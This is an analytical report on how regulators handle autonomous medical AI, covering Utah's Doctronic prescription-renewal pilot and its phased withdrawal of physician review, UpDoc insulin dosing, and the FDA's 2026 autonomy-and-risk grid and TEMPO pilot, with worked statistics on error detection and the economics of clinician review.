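A critic could reply that the clinician has approved a rule rather than each dose. If the dose changes twice a week for ten weeks, it changes 20 times under one approval. Meanwhile, the patient might lose weight, start taking steroids or develop kidney disease, any of which can change how much insulin is safe. UpDoc's listed inputs include none of these. Clinicians can follow a patient's data in the portal, and repeated dose cuts trigger a review, but the public documents don't mention a deadline for reapproving the plan.

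The supporters have the better argument about the calculation itself. A clinician who checked every dose would mostly repeat simple arithmetic, and waiting for the check could leave the patient's glucose high for longer. But the critic is right that the facts used in the calculation need checking, and a clinician who spoke to the patient might notice a new illness or ask about a bad night. UpDoc leaves much of that checking to the agent, which is the part of the system with the least published evidence.

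A periodic review of the plan would deal with changes in the patient's health, but the agent's reliability needs different evidence, such as how often it records the wrong glucose value or misses a symptom. The company would need to measure these errors among patients with different accents and ways of describing their symptoms. It would also need to test each language it adds separately, since an agent that recognises signs of low glucose in English may miss them in Mandarin.

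## Utah's prescription renewals: review that is meant to end

UpDoc's clinician approves a dosing rule, and the software then applies it without further approval. In Utah, doctors have been checking every prescription that Doctronic's AI renews, but only as the first phase of a plan to stop checking them in advance. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot on January 6, 2026, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. Doctronic already ran a free health chatbot and sold video visits with doctors.

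People with chronic conditions often run out of refills and must wait for a doctor to approve more. Utah wants to know whether software can make that decision safely, and whether patients then miss fewer doses.

### From pill bottle to pharmacy

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. A renewal goes through these steps:

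1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. The software looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. If the dose or schedule has changed, a Utah-licensed clinician takes over.
4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
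5. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

The AI must hand off any case that is too complex, contains conflicting information or suggests that the drug may be causing a problem. Patients can ask for a human at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

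The original list had 192 drugs, including contraceptives, blood thinners and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list has no controlled substances, injectable drugs or short courses of antibiotics. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and a headache remedy containing butalbital.

In a policy memo of May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) also said that drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring were excluded. That is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose doctors normally check with blood tests. In the same memo, the office proposed requiring recent laboratory results for some blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.

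### When doctors stop checking first

The signed agreement has three phases.

| Phase | Patients covered | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

In phase one, physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026). The agreement as signed instead set the limit at 250 patients overall. The state later changed it, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. The office must still approve the move.

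The signed agreement uses the rate at which physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark, but it sets no minimum, although other Utah pilots have one. For example, a pilot for psychiatric refills requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 cases and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

In phase one, physicians stop bad renewals, and their decisions show how often the AI is wrong. In phase two, they can still measure its errors, but by the time they find one, the patient may have taken the drug for days. In phase three, no physician will see most of the errors.

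### Five months of results

In May 2026, the state published a data sheet with results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describe the data sheet. Neither article gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The table converts the percentages into cases per 1,000 requests.

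| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but a second approved | 43 |
| Neither physician approved | 22 |
| **AI passed the case to a physician** | **280** |
| Physician agreed that this was appropriate | 193 |
| Physician thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. For the other 9%, the first physician wanted something more, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. The 97% figure counts every recommendation that at least one of the two considered appropriate.

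The 91% figure better indicates how often a single reviewer would have approved the AI's decision. Second physicians looked only at the cases the first had questioned, so their opinions could only raise the figure. They might also have questioned some renewals that the first physician approved. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, describes clinicians as agreeing with the AI as often as with one another. The published percentages can't confirm that, because second physicians didn't review every case.

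Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each renewal based on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient taking blood pressure tablets has been getting dizzy on standing up, but this is missing from that information, a physician may see nothing wrong and agree with the AI. The state has started an independent evaluation, but no results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office concluded that its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did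 not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

The evidence from before the launch concerned a different task. In its proposal, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the Department of Commerce has used a figure of more than 99% to describe how often the AI's prescription recommendations matched doctors'. If that figure comes from the same study, it provides little evidence about renewals, because choosing a treatment for a sore throat is not much like deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner.

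### What 250 cases can show

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^250. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 12 in 1,000 renewals. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer.

| Cases reviewed, with no serious error | Highest error rate still plausible |
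|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 2,250 | 0.13% |

The change to counting by medication group was therefore an improvement. Under the original rule, a group that supplied 20 of the 250 patients could have moved to phase two with an error rate of nearly 14%. If the state uses the nine classes on Doctronic's drug list as its groups, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals before every class has reached phase two, although the limit for each class is still 1.2%.

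One generous assumption in the calculation is that the cases are independent. The original rule counted patients, but the new one counts prescriptions. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people.

Another assumption is that the physicians recognise every serious error. If they noticed only 60% of them, finding none in 250 cases would be compatible with a true serious-error rate of 2%.

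The reviewed cases can justify ending review only if the software also stays the same. Physicians found the system overly cautious, and Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Tuning could help patients who now wait unnecessarily, but the cases already reviewed would then come from an earlier version. The agreement doesn't appear to require the count of reviewed cases to restart after such a change. The state's data sheet described the caution as welcome in a new system and said the office was not rushing to reduce it.

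Monthly sampling in phase three would be slow to reveal a problem. If the AI renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1.2% of them contained a serious error, a 5% sample would include none of those errors in more than half of months.

### What Utah could and could not waive

States decide who may practise medicine. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that most state laws assume a prescriber is a licensed human. Utah's legislature created the AI office in 2024 and lets it suspend state rules for one company for a limited time, if the agency that enforces them agrees.

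Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for unlawful practice when its AI authorises a renewal. It also will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the licensing standards for these doctors as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that waiver.

Patients keep the right to sue. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now says publicly that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

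Utah could not waive federal law, and the agreement leaves Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs. The software seems to fit the definition of a device, since Doctronic intends it to decide whether a patient's treatment should continue. The exemption for decision support would be hard to claim in phases two and three, when no clinician reviews the decision before it takes effect. It would be easier to claim in phase one, when a physician approves each renewal, but Doctronic's published plan to stop requiring that approval is evidence of a different intended use.

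The FDA has apparently decided not to get involved. Deseret News (2026) reports that the agency has indicated that autonomous prescribing systems fall outside its regulatory scope. In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. Software outside the FDA's scope needs no authorisation, whereas a decision not to intervene might only be enforcement discretion. The FDA does not appear to have published a formal decision clarifying which it meant.

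Some legal experts argue that such systems should be treated as devices and held to the same rigorous standards, according to Deseret News. The FDA's review of UpDoc's insulin dosing gives them some support, since it is not obvious why software that decides whether a patient stays on a diabetes pill should need less review. The best reply is that renewing a prescription is a professional act, which states have always regulated. That explains why Utah has a say in who may renew prescriptions, but a state's authority over doctors doesn't normally exempt the products they use from federal law.

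### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, they wrote, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

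The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal. That was a fair reason not to suspend it in April, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to phases two and three, when the reviews that made the pilot safe in April would come too late or not happen.

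The office gave a better answer in its May memo by comparing the pilot with ordinary practice. Covering clinicians often approve refills from a queue, with little review of recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already give some patients an emergency refill without a prescriber's approval. If the usual review is that limited, replacing it may harm patients less than the board fears.

But the office conceded that the comparison is only a partial defence. A local pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. A patient's history also matters most in chronic disease, and pharmacy records don't contain it. They won't show, for example, that someone renewing an antidepressant has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, or that a patient's kidneys are failing.

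The office considered requiring access to the patient's full medical record for renewal. It decided against this partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and such a rule could shut out the people the pilot might help most. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and record why any decline.

For some riskier drugs, the office proposed bringing clinicians back at set points. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the AI would ask about bleeding, symptoms of brain haemorrhage, new painkillers and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The patient would also have to see a physician after about 90 days and regularly from then on. This seems a better use of physicians' time than having them approve every renewal, because an examination or a blood test can reveal something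 missing from the AI's notes.

In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence of safety. It argued that agreement rates alone are not enough, and that the renewals physicians questioned show why physicians should stay involved. The first argument is strong, since an AI and a physician can agree while both miss the same problem. The other is weaker, because second physicians thought most of the questioned renewals were fine, and an unnecessary query can leave a patient without medicine.

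Patients may also miss check-ups, which no error rate would capture. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises an article by the health law scholar Michelle Mello, points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in. In favour of AI renewals, the office cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, including their cost. The pilot hasn't yet shown how much of that share AI renewals can prevent.

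### After the first year

Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in phase one. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026. In late November, the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* still gave that end date and said any continuation was up to the office, but did not say whether the office had decided.

The board and the office now have a joint working group, but they have little national guidance to draw on. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), a representative of the Federation of State Medical Boards said at the June meeting that the federation's guidance treats AI as a tool to assist clinicians and doesn't cover autonomous use.

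Utah also has refill pilots with two more companies, Legion Health and August AI, and has gone beyond renewals by allowing Nolla Health to use AI to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it. In the first stage of a pilot like Nolla's, two physicians must approve each AI-generated prescription. To leave that stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and stop every case that its rules require it to stop. Doctronic's results would meet the 95% threshold only if the second physician's opinion counted as well as the first's.

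The office has asked the medical board to help assess about 40 further proposals. One of its ideas for permanent regulation resembles a doctor's career, with FDA-evaluated training, a state-monitored "digital residency", and continuing enforcement by the licensing division. Supervision would still be phased out as the AI proved itself, but the FDA would have a role from the start. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects to the general pattern, warning that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

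Arizona and Texas have similar programmes for waiving state rules, and Wyoming was preparing one when Utah announced its pilot. In Congress, the proposed SANDBOX Act would let AI companies seek temporary waivers from federal regulations. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, also a bill, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state permits it and the FDA has authorised the product. Doctronic has Utah's permission, but the FDA does not appear to have authorised its software.

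## The FDA's 2026 proposal to grade autonomy

Software either qualifies for the federal decision-support exemption or doesn't, whereas Utah plans to withdraw physicians' review in stages. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper the FDA released on August 18, 2026, suggests a more gradual federal approach that would rate each software function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

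The FDA asked 26 questions in the paper and gave the public until October 19 to answer them. The paper is neither final nor draft guidance, and it changes no rules. The FDA declined to address whether it already has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

### Four examples on the grid

Risk rises along two axes in the FDA's grid, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The first axis covers what the software does. It can give information without pushing the user towards any step, give information that directs the user to act, act under a health professional's supervision, or act fully autonomously. The second axis covers the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

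The table places four of the paper's examples on the activity axis. The last column illustrates what a mistake could do.

| What the software does | Activity | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a risk score for a future cardiovascular event | Non-directive information | Lead a doctor to start or skip preventive treatment, usually with time to reconsider |
| Tells a patient with chest pain whether to seek emergency care | Action-directing information | Keep someone who is having a heart attack at home |
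| Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Autonomous action | Usually little harm, though an allergic reaction can be serious |
| Starts a set of orders for clot-dissolving drugs in a stroke | Autonomous action | Cause fatal bleeding in the brain |

The strep and stroke programs are equally autonomous, but the FDA treats the stroke program as riskier. In the strep example, the infection is already confirmed, so the software doesn't have to diagnose it. The stroke program has to identify the type of stroke correctly, because a clot-dissolving drug can kill someone whose stroke was caused by bleeding.

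Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points out that software can rank high even when it only provides information, as with the chest pain decision and advice on adjusting insulin. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. UpDoc's dose instructions would presumably rank high, although the patient injects the insulin.

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. For example, a chatbot's instruction to double tonight's insulin would be just as directive if the chatbot also recommended talking to a doctor.

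A conversation can also become more directive as it goes on. A patient might ask what a blood thinner does, then whether it causes bruising, then whether to skip tonight's tablet. The FDA is therefore considering rating chatbots on realistic conversations instead of single answers. It would also count unnecessary alarm as a harm, so a chatbot couldn't earn a good safety rating by sending everyone to the emergency department.

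### How a grid differs from a line

Clinician review is an incomplete guide to risk. Suppose two programs are each wrong in 20 of every 1,000 cases. One recommends stroke treatment to a clinician, who corrects 60% of its errors, so 8 reach patients. The other prescribes strep antibiotics without review, so all 20 reach patients. If the average stroke error does ten times as much harm as the average strep error, the supervised program does four times as much harm in total. A rule based only on clinician review would regulate the safer program more heavily.

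The grid would not replace the existing exemption, which helps determine whether software is a device. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) concludes that the FDA's proposal leaves the policy on decision support unchanged and that the two frameworks don't match exactly.

Independent review is still one influence on risk in the grid. The same output may rank as riskier for a patient than for a professional, or for a generalist than for a specialist, because the less expert user is less able to recognise a mistake. Measurements and signal analysis may also rank as riskier, even when they don't direct anyone to act, because users often can't verify them.

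The FDA is considering making some of these adjustments on the consequences axis, which is an odd place for them. A patient who can't check an insulin dose is more likely to take an overdose, but the overdose itself is no more dangerous. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, a standard for managing device risks that considers the probability of harm separately from its severity. By that logic, a user's ability to catch errors belongs with probability. Separating the two would also make it clearer whether a manufacturer should make errors easier to catch or less harmful.

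### What the grid leaves open

A company building a chatbot for doctors could place it on the grid and still not know whether it needs the FDA's permission. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper doesn't say which functions are devices, what evidence each region of the grid would need, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes. Medmarc's *FDA Seeks Feedback on Oversight of Generative Artificial Intelligence* adds that the FDA doesn't say whether the combination of full autonomy and severe consequences would put a product in class III.

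Lawyers disagree about how much the paper should matter to companies now. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises makers that consider their generative AI tools exempt, or covered by enforcement discretion, to reconsider that view. This advice is prudent for products that patients use directly, but the paper does not withdraw any existing exemption. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, notes that the FDA deliberately avoided using the chart to settle device status, risk class or evidence requirements, but thinks the chart offers a clue to the agency's thinking.

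In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two axes but asks for clearer criteria for placing a product on them. It warns that a small difference in how a maker describes a device could lead to a very different regulatory burden, and that makers might then design around the category boundaries instead of the risk. The Chamber wants the FDA to use the grid to decide how much evidence to ask for, but not to determine a device's class or route to market.

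Treating risk as a continuum would help with this problem but can't remove it, because a maker either needs a De Novo decision or doesn't, even if the amount of testing rises gradually with risk.

A five-level scheme for grading autonomy also appeared in the medical informatics journal JMIR in November 2026. No such scale has legal force unless a regulator adopts it, and the FDA's own grid may take years to become policy. Covington notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but important guidance came years later. In the meantime, policy emerged from decisions on individual products. The same could happen with generative AI, and an early clearance such as UpDoc's might then influence later makers more than the grid does.

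### Testing software the way medicine tests doctors

The FDA usually assesses software by testing it on a defined set of inputs. That is difficult with a chatbot, which can receive almost any question and answer the same one in different ways. Medical schools and licensing boards can't test a doctor on every patient the doctor will meet either, so they use exams and supervised practice. The discussion paper suggests a similar "competency-based" approach for software.

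The exam stage is benchmarking, which tests the device outside patient care. The paper lists ten elements in four groups, and only those relevant to a device's use and risk would apply to it.

| Group | Examples of what the tests would cover |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use despite manipulation, expressing uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge of guidelines, asking follow-up questions, calculating doses, communicating clearly |
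| Generalisability | Consistent answers to reworded questions, performance across accents and patient groups |
| Agentic conduct, for software that carries out tasks in several steps | Noticing when a tool has failed, stopping for human approval before an irreversible action |

The maker would have to test the finished product, not just the language model inside it. A good model can perform badly with a poor prompt or a confusing screen, so a model's exam score alone would be weak evidence of how well the device works.

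The counterpart to supervised practice is clinical confirmation. Innolitics describes five methods, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

- Running the device on past patients' data.
- Shadow deployment, in which it processes current cases but clinicians don't see its output.
- Conversations with actors trained to play patients.
- Review of the device's work on real cases by qualified clinicians.
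- A prospective clinical study, which could be a randomised trial.

According to the paper, some devices will probably not need a prospective study. It also allows another language model to judge the results, provided the judge is independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the device's model.

The result would depend heavily on which clinicians the software has to match. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* quotes two options from the paper: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice". These standards could be far apart. In the sepsis experiment described earlier, physicians without AI chose the best treatment less than half the time, so software could match a typical physician and still be wrong in most of those cases.

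The FDA also asks whether the comparison should sometimes be with the care patients would get without the device, including a long wait or no care at all. This seems the right comparison for a product like IDx-DR, because many of its patients would otherwise skip their eye exam. It would be too lenient for software that replaces an available specialist.

For supervised software, the most useful idea may be that the FDA could evaluate the clinician and the AI as a team, which the current exemption doesn't require. Benchmarking would also test for communication that encourages automation bias.

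The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it implies that software has general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks under defined conditions. Its concern is reasonable, because a doctor who passes an exam can usually handle a reworded question, while a model that passes might not. But the paper's tests of rewording and long conversations check for that weakness, so the disagreement may be more about the word than the testing.

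Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. She thinks it is harder to decide how to set pass marks for a product that gives varying outputs and may keep changing. The paper doesn't discuss how to define the design requirements that those pass marks would come from.

### Less certainty before launch, more monitoring after it

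The FDA asks whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitored the device more closely in use. For this monitoring, the paper suggests repeating the benchmark tests, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for declines in performance as patients, data or the underlying model change.

Innolitics strongly supports this trade. It argues that a study before launch measures one version of a product on one group of patients, and that paying for it can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet. It also argues that monitoring catches failures no earlier study could have predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest, but its point about changing products is sound. The developer of a language model can update the model without the device maker doing anything, and a study of the old version would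 not show how the new one behaves.

But like Utah's monthly checks, reviews of sampled conversations can miss rare errors. Suppose a health chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month and makes a serious error in one of every 1,000. Clinicians who review a random 500 conversations each month would find at least one error in about 39% of months. If an update tripled the error rate, that would rise to about 78%. A single month's review could therefore easily miss the change, even though the number of patients given seriously wrong answers would rise from about 100 to 300 a month.

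Repeating the benchmark tests every night, as Innolitics has proposed, could reveal a problem much sooner. But the tests can reveal only the kinds of error they cover, so they would work best alongside reviews of real conversations. Neither method undoes the harm to patients who use the device before anyone notices the fault. Accepting uncertainty is therefore much easier to justify for advice on poison ivy than for stroke treatment.

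The FDA may also be less willing to make the trade than the paper implies. Lenz points out that earlier guidance allowed data collected after launch to fill some evidence gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to permit this. She adds that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

Device makers would need help from the companies that supply their language models. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files describing their training data, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to these files in their own applications. But the FDA acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

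### A pilot that postpones authorisation

The FDA has already begun a limited version of this trade. Its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, announced in December 2025, lets some makers supply devices before the agency has authorised them, while they collect data on how well the devices work. The devices need not use generative AI. The pilot is linked to ACCESS, a Medicare programme that makes recurring payments for managing chronic conditions.

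The main terms are:

- The device must aim to improve outcomes in particular conditions, including high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression.
- It must be for use alongside outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises, and must not present a potential for serious risk.
- The maker must be based in the United States and can use the pilot's terms only for care under ACCESS.
- The FDA will consider the maker's plans for collecting data, reducing risks and reporting problems.
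- The maker should eventually apply for authorisation, using the data from the pilot.

The FDA expects to select up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas. It began sending follow-up questions to some applicants in March 2026 but does not appear to have named any device it has admitted, so outsiders can't judge how much risk the agency is accepting in practice.

Makers can ask the FDA for a delay in authorisation, and can also ask it not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics board review, which normally protect people in studies of unauthorised devices. The agency will decide which requirements to relax for each device.

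Clinician supervision is looser in TEMPO than in the exemption. The clinician must supervise the patient's treatment, but the published terms don't require the clinician to be able to review each output. A depression app could talk to a patient every day while the clinician checks progress once a month.

Newberger (2025, *You Better Move Fast*) questions whether the FDA has the legal authority to let devices in the TEMPO pilot on to the market without authorisation while requiring it for similar devices outside the pilot. She notes that the agency had recently warned that there is no assurance that uncleared blood pressure products are safe and effective. Yet TEMPO covers devices for high blood pressure. She also thought it would be very odd to require authorisation after Medicare had already been paying for a device, which is what the FDA has since said it expects.

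The FDA usually applies enforcement discretion to a whole type of low-risk software, but TEMPO applies it to selected companies. If the pilot had ten places for makers of diabetes devices, an eleventh company with an equally safe product would need authorisation before it could sell to the same patients. A small pilot is easier to supervise, but that practical reason for the limit doesn't resolve Newberger's legal question.

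TEMPO may show whether makers collect useful data once they are being paid. But it excludes devices with a potential for serious risk, so it can't show whether monitoring can adequately replace earlier evidence for the more dangerous functions in the FDA's grid.

### Who should answer for the software

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

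The American Medical Association (AMA) called for oversight that reflects risk, protects patients and supports responsible innovation. According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), other provider groups want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

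Providers have an interest in shifting responsibility away from themselves, but they are right that a doctor sees too few cases to measure a product's error rate. Many hospitals would also struggle to measure it. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that, in an earlier consultation, the American Hospital Association said small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff and technical resources to manage complex AI.

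Under the FDA's paper, makers would be responsible for monitoring, though clinicians, hospitals and insurers might also have a role, according to MedTech Dive. Makers could hardly do it alone. If a chatbot tells a patient that chest pain is harmless and the patient has a heart attack two days later, the hospital will learn of the heart attack before the maker does.

The Chamber argues that the FDA shouldn't rate a product as riskier simply because patients use it, and should give more weight to whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. That is fair if the review works. Since clinicians in the experiments followed much of the wrong advice they saw, a maker should have to show how many errors its reviewers catch before the FDA gives it credit for the review.

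At a November 2024 meeting of FDA advisers, some panel members questioned whether the agency should oversee software that does a doctor's work, because it doesn't regulate the practice of medicine, RAPS reported. The FDA already regulates products that doctors use, but the objection is stronger when the software makes the clinical decision itself. If the FDA judged such software against a typical clinician, its approval would look rather like a medical licence, which states issue.

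The AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* distinguishes AI that supports health care from the practice of medicine. If prescribing counts as practicing medicine, the strep program would be unacceptable however few mistakes it made. The FDA's grid, by contrast, would allow for the possibility that software can prescribe some drugs safely.

The FDA's position on prescribing is unclear. It has reportedly treated systems like Utah's as outside its scope, but its discussion paper uses autonomous antibiotic prescribing to illustrate how it might rate a device's risk. The two positions may be compatible, because the paper doesn't say which functions are devices. But a company that wanted to sell the strep program could not tell from them whether it needed permission from the FDA, a state, or both.

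## Whether the rule changes how products are designed

A maker usually must decide who will check its software long before the FDA, a state or a court decides how to treat it. The table compares eight products by who reviews their output, what evidence their regulators required, and which design feature helps each one fit the rules.

| Product | Who reviews, and when | Evidence required | Feature that fits the rules |
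|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | No specialist reads the photographs, but one examines referred patients | A trial that enrolled 900 patients | Narrow patient group, one camera, one screening result |
| ContaCT | A radiologist reads every scan in parallel | Accuracy on 300 past scans, and notification times | No marks on the image, and no scans leave the queue |
| ChestLink (Europe) | Radiologists read only the films it doesn't clear | Assessment by a notified body | Reports only films it confidently classes as normal |
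| Epic's sepsis model | A nurse or doctor, after each alert | None known | A clinician decides on treatment, but the alerts are urgent |
| Sepsis ImmunoScore | The doctor who ordered the test, before treatment | A validation study of 746 patients | No alerts or continuous monitoring |
| OpenEvidence | The doctor who asked, before acting | None known | Cited sources, and access for professionals only |
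| UpDoc | A clinician sets the plan in advance, and nobody reviews each dose | Software, security and usability tests | A fixed algorithm calculates the dose |
| Doctronic (Utah) | A physician, before each renewal in phase one | Physicians' review of the first 250 prescriptions in each group | No new drugs or dose changes |

Almost every feature in the last column also has a medical or commercial purpose. UpDoc's fixed algorithm made the product easier to clear, but it also stops a chatbot from making up insulin doses. Doctors would probably want OpenEvidence's citations under any law. A design's fit with a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule caused the design.

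### Three kinds of adaptation

The exemption and the FDA's review process could change a product in three ways:

- The maker keeps a clinician in the workflow who would otherwise be unnecessary.
- The maker changes the output or its description, for example by offering a list instead of one answer, adding citations, or replacing an alarm with a watchlist.
- The maker limits what the model decides, for example by letting it hold the conversation while a fixed rule sets the dose.

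These adaptations affect patients differently. A clinician may catch some of the software's errors. A list or a new label protects patients from those errors only if it helps the clinician notice them. A fixed rule prevents some errors but can't correct wrong information from the model.

### When removing the clinician pays

An invented example shows how strong the incentive to keep a clinician could be. A company's software uses ordinary entries in patients' records to recommend changes to their blood pressure tablets. If a doctor reviews each recommendation, the software is exempt and can go on sale today. The review takes two minutes and costs the clinic $6, and the company earns $4 a case.

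An autonomous version would save the clinic the $6. Suppose the company could add all of that to its price and earn $10 a case. It would first need FDA authorisation, which would cost $10 million, including studies, and delay the launch by a year. Whichever version the company sells, a rival product will end its sales five years from today.

For each case the software handles per year, the company would earn $20 over five years from the exempt version, or $40 over four years from the autonomous one. The extra $20 covers the $10 million only if it handles at least 500,000 cases a year.

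More generally, let *C* be the added cost of authorisation, *T* the years until sales end, *d* the delay in years, *m* the company's earnings per case from the exempt version, and *s* the saving from removing the clinician. The break-even volume is *C* / (*Ts* − *d*(*m* + *s*)). The last column of the table assumes the company sells the exempt version while it waits, which changes the formula to *C* / ((*T* − *d*)*s*).

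| Delay | Cases a year needed, with no sales during the delay | Cases a year needed, selling the exempt version meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 333,000 | 333,000 |
| 6 months | 400,000 | 370,000 |
| 1 year | 500,000 | 417,000 |
| 2 years | 1,000,000 | 556,000 |
| 3 years | Autonomy never pays | 833,000 |

A long delay can therefore rule out autonomy at any volume, unless the company has something to sell in the meantime. Starting with a version whose output clinicians review makes commercial sense and also lets the company collect evidence.

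Actual costs vary widely. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage device firms that put the average cost of the 510(k) route at $24 million and the delay at ten months. With those figures, the company would need about 1.1 million cases a year. The survey dates from 2010 and relies on self-reported data. UpDoc, which needed no clinical study, may have spent far less.

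The incentive is different for software that reads images, because it needs FDA authorisation with or without a clinician. The design choice therefore affects only the evidence required, and keeping a clinician can add to it. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, Harrison.ai complains about the cost of the reader studies that assistive diagnostic software generally needs. The autonomous system IDx-DR did not need such a study.

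### How many authorised products are autonomous

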